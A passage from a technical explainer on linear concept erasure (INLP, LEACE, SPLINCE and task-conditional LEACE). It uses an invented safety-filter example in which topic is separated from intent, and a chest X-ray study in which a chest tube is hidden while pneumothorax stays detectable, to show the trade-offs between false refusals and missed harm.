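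These tests are harsher than normal use of INLP in that Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain its final layer. When Kumar and colleagues retrained it after every round, sensitivity was about 10% instead of 25% when accuracy first fell. Accuracy still dropped by more than 20% when agreement was above 0.8. Retraining therefore reduces the damage, but a safety team that edits a chat model often can't retrain the layers above the edit.

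### Present but unused

Information is present in a representation if a probe can read it. A classifier uses the information if changing it would change the classifier's output. In the example with doctors and nurses, gender is fully present before the edit, but the fair classifier doesn't use it, because moving someone along the gender axis never changes the output. Elazar and Goldberg counted removal as a failure if a probe could still read race or gender. Kumar and colleagues object that the classifier might not have used that information.

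A probe can also predict a concept that the model's representation doesn't encode. If topic and intent agree in 80% of requests, a probe can predict topic with 80% accuracy from intent alone. In the negation task, probe accuracy after adversarial training levelled off in proportion to the agreement between the labels. That result is compatible with either complete or incomplete removal.

To measure use where nobody can edit the concept in the text, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It looks at the minority examples, in which the usual correlation between task and concept breaks down, and compares a classifier's accuracy there with that of a clean classifier that does not use the concept:

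spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on minority examples) / (clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

In the invented requests, the minority is the 200 harmless requests on dangerous topics and the 30 harmful ones on ordinary topics. A filter that reacts only to topic gets all 230 wrong, so its score is 1. If a clean filter classified 90% of them correctly and another filter 60%, the second would score 0.33.

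On the artificial task, the score closely tracked the sensitivity that the researchers measured by editing the texts, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise. But it can mislead in a safety setting. A filter that guesses at random uses no information from the request, yet it would score 0.44 against the same clean filter. A filter that refuses nothing would score only 0.03, because 200 of the 230 minority requests are harmless. Computing the score separately for harmless and harmful minority requests would be better.

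By this measure, adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words, and it made no significant difference on the two Twitter tasks. When it started from a clean classifier, it increased reliance on the concept. Kumar and colleagues offer a geometric explanation like the one for probes. Two encoders can leave the adversary equally accurate, but if the one that retains some gender information gives the profession classifier a wider margin, training favours that encoder.

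Erasing a concept that a model represents can make the model worse at its task even if it never used the concept, as happened with Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers. This undermines amnesic probing, a popular way of interpreting models in which researchers remove a concept from a model's representations with INLP and conclude that the model relied on it if performance drops. Erasing topic from a chat model might likewise impair its recognition of harmful requests by damaging the evidence of intent, so the drop would not prove that the model had been judging by topic.

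Researchers who use amnesic probing often compare the drop in task performance with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. This comparison is a weak safeguard against tilted probes, because their directions point towards the task features more than random ones do.

Unchanged performance also does not prove that the model ignored the concept, since the erasure may have been incomplete. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared several kinds of edit at a model's final layer and found that INLP changed other properties little but left much of the target concept in place. The strength of the edit may explain the apparent conflict with the collapse that Kumar and colleagues observed. In the 2024 comparison, stronger settings did more damage to other properties, and Kumar and colleagues kept projecting until little of the task remained.

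### Which failures come from the probe

Later work traced several of INLP's problems to how it chooses directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that the support vector machine, which Ravfogel and colleagues usually used as the probe, sets its direction mainly by the examples near the boundary. Examples deep inside each group have little or no influence, so the groups' averages can remain well apart after one projection. They instead project out the difference between the two averages, which every example affects. One such projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers, while INLP needed 10 to 15.

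For the six people, this method deletes the direction (1, 6) instead of (1, 1), so it removes much less of the profession axis. The fair classifier still classifies all of them correctly. Some mixing remains, because the female doctor now has a profession value of 1.46 and male doctor B only 0.65.

INLP's extra rounds also had effects that had little to do with gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had reported that INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgments of similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by following their single projection with random ones.

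The number of rounds is also a poor measure of how many directions a concept occupies. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions span gender. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample to this kind of inference in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. Suppose the sign of a number S determines the concept, N is independent noise, and the representation is (S + aN, N) for a fixed nonzero a. A probe with direction (1, −a) recovers S exactly. After INLP projects it out, only the direction (a, 1) is left, and the representation's dot product with it is aS + (a² + 1)N. This still depends on S, so INLP needs a second round. With a = 0 it needs only one, although both representations contain the same information. Projecting out the difference between the two groups' averages removes the concept in one round either way, because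 N has the same average in both groups.

Estimating the concept and task directions together can also prevent damage. In an experiment in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023), accuracy on one minority group fell from 63% to 58% with INLP as the correlation between the concept and task labels grew. It stayed between 82% and 84% with joint estimation and fell to 70% with no removal. But Holstege and colleagues note that methods that preserve more task information by removing different directions lose linear guardedness.

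Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. One problem they identified is that every INLP projection shrinks the representation. *Shielded Representations* (2023) avoids this by using the gradients of a nonlinear probe, a small neural network, to move each representation separately, so no dimension disappears for all examples at once. However, the network is still a trained probe and may rely on task features.

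Haghighatkhah and colleagues' single projection uses no trained probe, but a nonlinear classifier still recovered gender from the projected word vectors with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 85.0% after INLP. The projection can also reduce accuracy on the main task. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP with 300 probes to remove gender from BERT representations of biographies, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found accuracy of about 75% with either INLP or their single projection, which suggests that most of this loss did not come from deleting hundreds of directions.

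When the two labels correlate, the difference of averages itself points partly in the task's direction, as it did for topic and intent in the invented requests. Closed-form methods such as LEACE calculate their edit from averages and covariances, so they avoid the boundary effects of a trained probe. But they still have to make the two averages equal, and LEACE's calculation takes no account of which information the task needs.

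## Closed-form erasure and the attempt to protect a second signal

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, guarantees that no linear probe can detect the erased concept in the data used to calculate the edit. It does not guarantee that other information in the vectors, such as a person's profession or a sender's intent, survives the edit. A later method, SPLINCE, adds a condition that protects one such signal.

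### How LEACE works

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For a concept that is either present or absent, the covariance between the concept and one entry of the representation is

Cov(entry, concept) = p(1 − p) × (average with the concept − average without it)

where p is the share of examples that have the concept. The covariance is zero for every entry exactly when the two groups have the same average vector, and that is the condition for linear guardedness. So an engineer who wants to defeat every linear probe only has to bring a list of covariances to zero.

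Suppose an edit multiplies each vector by a matrix P and then adds a constant. Let d be the difference between the two groups' averages before the edit. The edit changes this difference to Pd, since the constant shifts both groups equally. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conclude that such an edit achieves linear guardedness if and only if Pd is zero.

Many matrices do this. The single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues is one of them, and it drops each vector perpendicularly onto the space at right angles to d. But the condition only fixes what P has to delete, not where the edited vectors land. LEACE uses this freedom to move the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance between the old vector and the new one:

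r(x) = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − μ)

LEACE applies the formula from right to left. It first subtracts μ, the average of all vectors, from x. The matrix W then whitens the result, rescaling the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two entries are correlated. Π keeps only the part along the whitened concept direction, Wd. W⁻¹ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x.

For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

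r(x) = x − [d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [d · Σ⁻¹d] × d

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. LEACE and the single projection both move each vector along d. They disagree about how far. The single projection measures the vector's extent along d itself, while LEACE measures it along Σ⁻¹d, which gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot for other reasons.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two independent quantities, a and z, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The representation is (a, a + z), and z is the concept to erase. Only the second entry has an average that depends on z. Orthogonal projection and LEACE both remove z, but they change the representation by different amounts. The projection sets the second entry to zero, which gives (a, 0) and an average squared change of 2. LEACE uses the first entry, which contains no information about z, to restore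 a in the second. This gives (a, a) and an average squared change of 1.

LEACE's edit is also the smallest under any other distance based on an inner product, so giving some dimensions more weight would not change the edit. But the smallest edit isn't necessarily the least harmful, and LEACE removes any evidence of intent that lies along d.

### Erasing at one layer and at every layer

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's representations of biographies, as Ravfogel and colleagues had done with INLP. After erasure, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They measured bias as the gap, within each profession, between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier identified correctly. The root-mean-square gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

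Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. Retraining undid about two thirds of the improvement in fairness, even though no linear probe could detect gender. Linear guardedness allows this because it equalises the average scores of all women and all men, whereas the gap compares women and men within the same profession, such as female and male nurses.

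They also repeated an amnesic probing experiment, which removes information about words' parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT and measures how much worse the model gets at filling in missing words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so researchers who used only INLP would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT relies on parts of speech.

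Because LEACE does so little damage to other information, it can be applied at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes what all later layers receive, so Belrose and colleagues worked through the layers in order, fitting and applying an eraser at each one before passing the edited vectors to the next. They scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models and measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, where lower is better. Four of the seven are shown here.

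| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Scrubbed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Scrubbed with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequencies | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

SAL (spectral attribute removal) extends the single orthogonal projection to concepts with more than two values. It did more damage than LEACE in all seven models, although both methods remove the same linear information. Much of SAL's damage must therefore come from changes that aren't needed to erase the concept.

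Scrubbing parts of speech with LEACE also made the largest Pythia model predict worse than a guesser that ignores context. A model needs parts of speech for almost every word it predicts, so scrubbing "poison" would presumably do far less harm on ordinary text, and Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on much narrower concepts. LEACE's projection also isn't orthogonal, so it can lengthen vectors, and at some layers the numbers grew until the model's output was meaningless. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE's matrix with an orthogonal projection. Both matrices send d to zero, so any blend of the two does as well.

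### Adding a signal to protect

Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE, which they first called SPLICE, to erase one label while protecting another. In the safety version, let c be the average representation of harmful requests minus the average of harmless ones. LEACE requires Pd = 0. SPLINCE also requires Pc = c, so the edit leaves this difference unchanged, which is equivalent to preserving the representation's covariance with the intent label. SPLINCE makes the smallest edit that meets both conditions.

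The second condition is useful if a filter already exists. Such a filter typically computes a linear score. The difference between its average scores for harmful and harmless requests is the dot product of the filter's direction with c. SPLINCE leaves this difference unchanged for every linear filter, including those the engineer has never seen.

The two conditions contradict each other if c and d are parallel, because P would then have to delete and preserve the same direction. This would happen if a model stored topic and intent as a single alarm signal. When c and d are nearly parallel, a solution exists, but it greatly lengthens some vectors. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) proved in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that a linear map which keeps one direction and deletes another must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two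 directions. This minimum factor is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99, and the map also amplifies any noise in those vectors.

Samanta and colleagues also tried LEACE on small networks they built to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Two of the features, A and B, lay at opposite ends of the same axis, so no linear map could delete B's direction and keep A's. LEACE erased B, lowering its AUROC to 0.502, but the average error in reconstructing A more than doubled, from 0.0203 to 0.0440.

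SPLINCE also protects only the labels the engineer names. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, point out that the other concepts worth protecting are usually unknown, which makes it hard to write erasure as a constrained optimisation. A safety team could protect a label for intent and still damage the model's evidence about other things, such as whether the sender is a child or in distress.

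### When the choice of eraser makes no difference

Holstege and colleagues also proved a theorem that limits what their own method can achieve. If two erasers delete the same directions, and an engineer then trains an unregularised linear classifier on the edited vectors until it can't improve, the two classifiers make identical predictions. (Regularisation is a penalty on large weights.)

If one eraser maps two requests to the same point, the requests differ only in the deleted directions, so the other eraser also maps them to a single point. A linear map can therefore turn either set of edited vectors into the other, and any linear score on one set is also available on the other, possibly with different weights. Training picks the best score from the same collection whichever eraser is used.

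For a concept with two values, LEACE, SPLINCE and the single projection all delete only d, so the theorem applies to all three. In the chest X-ray experiments of He and colleagues, linear classifiers retrained after SPLINCE came within 0.009 of those retrained after LEACE, so protecting the covariance with the diagnosis gave the retrained classifiers almost no benefit.

Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE beat earlier erasers on Bias in Bios, the collection of biographies used in the BERT experiments, and on Winobias, a set of sentences like the one about the CEO and the receptionist, used to test whether a model resolves pronouns by stereotype. They also report that it removed the protected attribute with minimal damage to the main task. By their theorem, SPLINCE has no advantage over LEACE when an unregularised linear classifier is trained to its optimum on the edited vectors, so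 any advantage must come from another setting, such as one with regularisation or with later layers that stay frozen.

If a classifier is trained with regularisation, the scale of the edited vectors matters. When an eraser shrinks a useful direction, the classifier needs large weights to use it, and the penalty discourages large weights. In a frozen model, such as a chat model edited while it runs, nothing downstream can adapt, so both the scale and the position of the edited vectors affect the output.

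### Topic and intent on two axes

The 1,000 invented requests illustrate how all of these erasers affect the evidence of intent. Suppose a model stores intent and topic on separate axes, each coded as +1 or −1. In (intent, topic) coordinates, the request about killing the neighbour's dog is at (1, 1), and the question about the wine stain is at (−1, −1). The average request on a dangerous topic is at (0, 1), and the average of the others is at (−0.9, −1). The difference between these averages is d = (0.9, 2), which leans 24 degrees from the topic axis towards the intent axis.

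Deleting one direction from a two-dimensional space leaves a single coordinate, which here runs at right angles to d.

| Request | Intent before erasure | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Killing the neighbour's dog (harmful, dangerous topic) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Getting the grandmother's password (harmful, ordinary topic) | 1 | 1.32 |
| Painkillers that poison dogs (harmless, dangerous topic) | −1 | −1.32 |
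| Removing a wine stain (harmless, ordinary topic) | −1 | −0.50 |

Both requests on the dangerous topic now score as safer than their counterparts on ordinary topics. The dog owner's question scores lower than the one about the wine stain, which is odd but helps reduce false refusals. The score for the request to kill a dog is lowered by the same amount.

Up to scale, the new score is intent − 0.45 × topic, where 0.45 is the association β. The score therefore measures a request's intent relative to what is usual for its topic. Half of the requests on dangerous topics are harmful, while harmful requests on ordinary topics are unusual, so a harmful request on a dangerous topic scores lower than an equally harmful one on an ordinary topic.

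Every linear eraser that deletes only d keeps this coordinate. LEACE and SPLINCE differ only in where they put it. The next table gives each position as (intent, topic).

| Request | Before | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, dangerous topic | (1, 1) | (0.46, −0.20) | (0.84, 0.64) |
| Harmful, ordinary topic | (1, −1) | (1.36, −0.20) | (2.08, 1.40) |
| Harmless, dangerous topic | (−1, 1) | (−1.54, −0.20) | (−1.92, −1.04) |
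| Harmless, ordinary topic | (−1, −1) | (−0.64, −0.20) | (−0.68, −0.28) |

LEACE gives every request the same topic value. It measures the topic correctly from the topic axis, but it has to remove it by moving each request along the direction d, which also removes 0.45 units of intent for every unit of topic.

Suppose a frozen filter refuses any request whose intent value is above 0.5. Before the edit, it makes no mistakes. After LEACE, it misses all 200 harmful requests on dangerous topics because their intent values have dropped to 0.46. After SPLINCE, their values are 0.84, so the filter catches them. SPLINCE therefore has an advantage when nobody can retrain the filter. Moving the threshold to 0 would give perfect results with either eraser.

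As a side effect, SPLINCE writes intent onto the topic axis. Harmful requests had higher topic values on average before the edit, and SPLINCE has to preserve that difference while removing the topic. The message to the grandmother ends up at 1.40, further towards "dangerous topic" than any request was before the edit, and the dog owner's question ends up at −1.04. A frozen chat model that used this axis to identify a request's topic might treat the message to the grandmother as a question about poison. SPLINCE also makes a larger edit than LEACE, with an average squared change of 1.59 compared with 1.15.

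Without noise, harmful requests in the example still score above harmless ones after erasure. But the smallest gap between them has narrowed from 2 to 1.1 in units of the intent axis, which matters once intent is hard to judge. Suppose each request's intent value includes normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the filter always uses the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes overall.

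| Requests | Mistakes before erasure | Mistakes after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful, dangerous topic | 19 missed | 72 missed |
| 30 harmful, ordinary topic | 3 missed | 1 missed |
| 200 harmless, dangerous topic | 4 refused | 0 refused |
| 570 harmless, ordinary topic | 12 refused | 40 refused |
| All 1,000 | 38 | 113 |

Erasure stops the filter from refusing harmless questions about dangerous subjects, which was the original problem. But the filter then misses more than a third of the harmful requests about those subjects and refuses three times as many ordinary questions. SPLINCE gives the same figures as LEACE because it widens the gap between harmful and harmless requests by 38% but also increases the noise by 38%.

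Some information about the topic also remains. Without noise, the four scores, from lowest to highest, alternate between dangerous and ordinary topics, starting with a dangerous one, so a nonlinear classifier with three cut-offs could recover the topic of every request.

He and colleagues proved that linear guardedness always causes some distortion of this kind in a linear score for the wanted label, as long as β is not zero and the score's average still differs between the two labels. An eraser could in principle use the thousands of dimensions in a real representation to spread the damage differently, but it could not avoid the damage under these conditions.

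## Chest tubes and collapsed lungs: erasing within each diagnosis

Hospitals that share X-rays for research sometimes send embeddings, the vectors an image model computes from the pictures, instead of the pictures themselves. A recipient can train a classifier on these vectors to detect a disease, but can also use them to learn other things about the patients. In November 2026, He and colleagues studied a case where the disease was pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air between it and the chest wall. The attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors insert to let the air out and which reveals that a patient has had invasive treatment. In the safety version, harmful intent corresponds to pneumothorax and the dangerous topic to the chest tube.

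They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, on which experts had marked both features.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tube** | 1,253 | 170 | 1,423 |
| **No tube** | 1,943 | 15,871 | 17,814 |
| **Total** | 3,196 | 16,041 | 19,237 |

Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The association β is therefore 0.77. It is much stronger than the 0.45 in the invented requests because the tube is a treatment for the disease.

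Classifiers learn this association. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a pneumothorax classifier on a different collection of X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a chest tube and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUROC of 0.87 hid this weakness because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a tube. The cases without a tube matter most to a doctor, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. A safety filter would fail in the same way if it recognised harmful requests mainly when they mentioned poison.

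### Guessing the tube and reading it

The presence of a tube can be guessed from the diagnosis alone with an AUROC of 0.886, just as topic can be guessed from intent alone. This is what He and colleagues call imputation, a term from *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022), which found that several published attacks meant to infer people's private attributes did no better than guessing from known correlations. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) calls the same thing fundamental leakage, because a representation that reveals the task label also reveals whatever can be inferred from that label.

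Conditional leakage is whatever the embedding adds to this guess. To measure it, He and colleagues give an attacker both the embedding and the diagnosis. They compute the AUROC only over pairs of patients who share a diagnosis, so guessing from the diagnosis alone scores 0.5.

Stadler and colleagues also proved that if every label is possible for every input, a representation that is highly useful for a task must leak more about some other attribute than the label reveals. This theorem doesn't rule out the goal of He and colleagues, who try to hide only one named attribute, or that of a safety engineer who wants to erase only topic.

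Leakage matters for different reasons in the two settings. The hospital worries that a curious recipient could recover the erased information. A safety filter doesn't need to keep a request's topic secret, but conditional leakage means that a later classifier could still treat two requests of equal intent differently because of their topics.

### Why a useful score has to shift

Suppose a linear classifier scores each X-ray for pneumothorax. Among images without a pneumothorax, let m₁ be the average score of those with a tube and m₀ the average of those without. Let d₁ and d₀ be the amounts by which a pneumothorax raises the average score with a tube and without one. Let π₁ be the share of images with a tube that show a pneumothorax (0.88) and π₀ the share of images without a tube that do (0.11), so β = π₁ − π₀.

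The average score of all images with a tube is m₁ + π₁d₁, since a share π₁ of them gets the extra d₁. For images without a tube it is m₀ + π₀d₀. Linear guardedness makes these two averages equal:

m₁ + π₁d₁ = m₀ + π₀d₀

Rearranging gives

m₁ − m₀ = π₀d₀ − π₁d₁

If a pneumothorax raises the score by the same amount d in both groups, the right-hand side becomes −βd. Among patients without a pneumothorax, those with a tube must then score 0.77d lower than those without a tube. The same shift applies to patients with a pneumothorax, so those with a tube score only 0.23d higher than patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

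A score with m₁ = m₀ would avoid the shift, but it would need π₁d₁ = π₀d₀, which means separating sick from well about eight times as far among patients without a tube as among patients with one. The only other solution is d₁ = d₀ = 0, which makes the score useless.

This proof explains the distortion in the two-axis example. It holds for any number of dimensions, any shape of data and any method of erasure, as long as the score is linear and the averages are exactly equal. An eraser guarantees exactly equal averages only on the data used to fit it.

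SPLINCE protects the diagnosis, but it can't avoid the conflict either. The covariance between an embedding and the presence of a tube has two parts. The first comes from differences between patients with the same diagnosis. The second arises because patients with tubes more often have a pneumothorax, and it is proportional to the difference between the average embeddings of the two diagnoses. Global erasure makes the two parts sum to zero. SPLINCE preserves the difference between the diagnoses, so the second part remains and the first must cancel it. The edited embedding must therefore contain linear information about the tube within at least one diagnosis.

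### Removing the attribute from nonlinear classifiers too

A stronger eraser could aim for full statistical independence, where representations have the same distribution with and without the attribute. No classifier of any kind could then recover the attribute from the representation alone. But He and colleagues prove, by almost the same argument, that the conflict remains.

In the invented requests, suppose that a filter refuses a share h₁ of harmful requests and a share h₀ of harmless ones, whatever their topic. Harmful requests make up 50% of those on dangerous topics and 5% of the others, so the overall refusal rates are

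dangerous topics: h₀ + 0.50 × (h₁ − h₀)

ordinary topics: h₀ + 0.05 × (h₁ − h₀)

Full independence requires these rates to be equal, so 0.45 × (h₁ − h₀) = 0, which means the filter must refuse harmful requests as often as harmless ones. The same holds at every threshold, so under full independence, a score that treats topics equally at each level of intent contains no information about intent.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the same result for learned features and shows what happens when the two goals hold only approximately. For a filter that either refuses or answers, let d be the share of harmful requests it refuses minus the share of harmless ones. Then β × d can't exceed the sum of two gaps between topics: the gap in overall refusal rates, and the larger of the gaps among harmless and among harmful requests. If a filter refuses 90% of harmful requests and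 5% of harmless ones in each topic group, d is 0.85. With β = 0.45, its gaps must total at least 0.85 × 0.45, or about 38 percentage points. An engineer can choose how to divide this disparity between the two gaps. If the filter treats people of equal intent equally, all of the disparity is in the overall refusal rates, where it reflects a real difference in how often people seek harm.

The proof assumes two levels of intent. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) shows that with more than two classes, both kinds of equality can hold together under strict conditions. This exception looks unhelpful for safety. Suppose intent can be benign, dual-use or malicious, and dangerous topics have 45 points fewer benign requests than other topics, 30 points more dual-use ones and 15 points more malicious ones. A filter that refuses every malicious request and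 answers every dual-use one would have to refuse a third of the benign requests to equalise its overall refusal rates across topics.

### The cost for topic and intent

The size of the shift determines which harmful requests become hard to recognise. He and colleagues derive a formula for this, assuming normally distributed scores with the same spread in all four groups. If harmful requests score 2 standard deviations above harmless ones on the same topic, the AUROC within that topic is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β at 0.45, global erasure lowers every score on a dangerous topic by 0.9 relative to ordinary topics.

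A harmful request on a dangerous topic then scores only 1.1 standard deviations above a harmless one on an ordinary topic, while the gap between a harmful request on an ordinary topic and a harmless one on a dangerous topic is 2.9. The 230 harmful and 770 harmless requests form 177,100 pairs.

| Harmful request | Harmless request | Pairs | AUROC after global erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous topic | Ordinary topic | 114,000 | 0.78 |
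| Dangerous topic | Dangerous topic | 40,000 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary topic | Ordinary topic | 17,100 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary topic | Dangerous topic | 6,000 | 0.98 |
| All | All | 177,100 | 0.83 |

If the score had ignored topic, every row would be 0.92. Erasure helps with the kind of pair that motivated it. The message to the grandmother now ranks above the dog owner's question 98% of the time. But only 3% of pairs are of this kind, while 64% are of the kind that erasure makes worse, such as the plan to kill the dog against the question about the wine stain.

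### Erasing within each label

He and colleagues keep the mathematics of LEACE and change what it erases. Their method, task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, removes only the part of the attribute's signal that exists among examples with the same task label. For requests, let c₀ be the covariance between the representation and topic among harmless requests, and c₁ the same among harmful ones. Each points from the average request on an ordinary topic to the average request on a dangerous topic, at a fixed level of intent. The edit is

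r(x) = x − W⁻¹Π_C W(x − μ)

W and μ are the whitening matrix and the overall average, as in LEACE. Π_C projects onto the span of the whitened directions Wc₀ and Wc₁, so the edit deletes two directions, or one if they are parallel. After the edit, requests with the same intent have the same average vector regardless of topic. Among affine edits that achieve this, TC-LEACE makes the smallest average squared change.

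Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples with both labels, but the fitted edit is the same for every vector and needs no labels. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier conditional method inside a network that transmits images and speech. It fitted a separate LEACE edit for each task class and predicted the class to choose which edit to apply. A safety filter built this way would have to predict the intent before it could erase the topic.

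In the two-axis example, requests with the same intent differ only along the topic axis, so TC-LEACE leaves the intent values at 1 and −1. It replaces each topic value with the average for that request's intent, 0.74 for harmful requests and −0.48 for harmless ones, which removes the topic information that is independent of intent.

This comparison of three filters uses the same noise as before (a standard deviation of 0.6 in the intent value). The first uses topic as evidence and sets the best threshold for each topic. The other two each apply the best single threshold to edited vectors.

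| | Harmful requests missed, dangerous topics | Harmless requests refused, dangerous topics | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic used as evidence | 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 29 |
| After TC-LEACE | 19 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 38 |
| After LEACE | 72 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 113 |

Conditional erasure more than halves false refusals on dangerous topics and does far less damage than global erasure. But it nearly doubles missed harm on those topics, because the filter can no longer use topic as evidence. An engineer has to decide whether that trade is worth making. In this example, moving the threshold without erasing anything would also trade one kind of mistake for the other.

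### What happened to the X-rays

For the main test, He and colleagues used 768-number embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. They fitted each eraser on one group of patients, trained attackers on a second group and measured the results on a third. The attackers were a linear classifier and a small neural network, and the combined figures below come from whichever did better in a validation check. All figures are AUROCs.

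| | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, combined attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused for linear classifiers, and it hid the chest tube within each diagnosis about as well. The extra damage from LEACE therefore gave the hospital no more of the protection it wanted. LEACE also suppressed guesses about the tube based on the diagnosis, but anyone allowed to know the diagnosis can make those guesses anyway.

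As the algebra predicts, LEACE hurt the linear classifier's detection of treated pneumothoraces more than untreated ones. In comparisons with patients who had neither condition, its AUROC fell from about 0.95 to 0.61 for treated cases and from 0.886 to 0.808 for untreated ones. A doctor might tolerate some of this loss, since untreated cases are more urgent. But a treated pneumothorax corresponds to a harmful request on a dangerous topic, such as a plan to poison someone, so a safety engineer couldn't accept the loss.

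Part of TC-LEACE's advantage could come from preserving the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE when no patient in the comparison had a tube (0.854 against 0.808), so the shortcut can't explain the whole advantage.

Before trying global erasure, an engineer can estimate how much it will lower AUROC. The formula for normal scores predicted that unequal pairings, where one patient has a tube and the other doesn't, would contribute 0.146 to LEACE's AUROC loss. The measured contribution was 0.128. The prediction was too high because LEACE made the averages only approximately equal for new patients. To apply the calculation to a safety filter, an engineer would need β and the filter's AUROC within each topic.

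The neural network's score on pneumothorax fell by only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of the diagnostic information was still there in nonlinear form. Most of the information about the tube also remained. The AUROC for detecting it within a diagnosis was about 0.77, well above chance. Neither eraser is meant to stop a nonlinear attacker.

Sampling error explains why the linear attacker also beat 0.5 after TC-LEACE, despite the guarantee. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which left about 100 for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. In a later analysis, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings the attacker would target. The linear attacker then scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, but 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. This fits the proof, since LEACE has to leave some linear information within a diagnosis even without sampling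 error.

Two other image models gave similar results, with TC-LEACE avoiding about three quarters of the linear loss. On these two models, it leaked slightly more than LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023. All three models used the same X-rays and the same pair of attributes, so they count as one medical case. Earlier exploratory runs had also used those X-rays.

He and colleagues also tested a published defence for medical embeddings, and it made conditional leakage worse. The defence subtracts the average difference between embeddings with and without a tube from every embedding with a tube. That difference is partly due to diagnosis, so subtracting it moves the embedding of a patient with a tube away from those of other patients with the same disease. A neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within a diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original embeddings, depending on the image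 model.

### Why the usual audits passed

LEACE's embeddings passed both checks that engineers commonly use. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, which LEACE guarantees by construction. The second check compares how well an attacker can predict the tube from the embedding with how well the task label, here the diagnosis, predicts it alone. The attacker scored 0.804 and the diagnosis alone scored 0.886, so the embedding appeared to reveal nothing extra. But among cases with the same diagnosis, the embedding still predicted the tube with a score of 0.771.

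The second check fails because a random patient with a tube and a random patient without one have different diagnoses about 80% of the time. An attacker who correctly ranks 81% of the pairs with different diagnoses and 77% of the pairs with the same diagnosis gets an overall AUROC of about 0.80. This is lower than the score from guessing by diagnosis alone, even though the attacker can rank patients with the same diagnosis better than chance and guessing cannot. A score above 0.886 would have proved conditional leakage, but a lower score doesn't rule it out.

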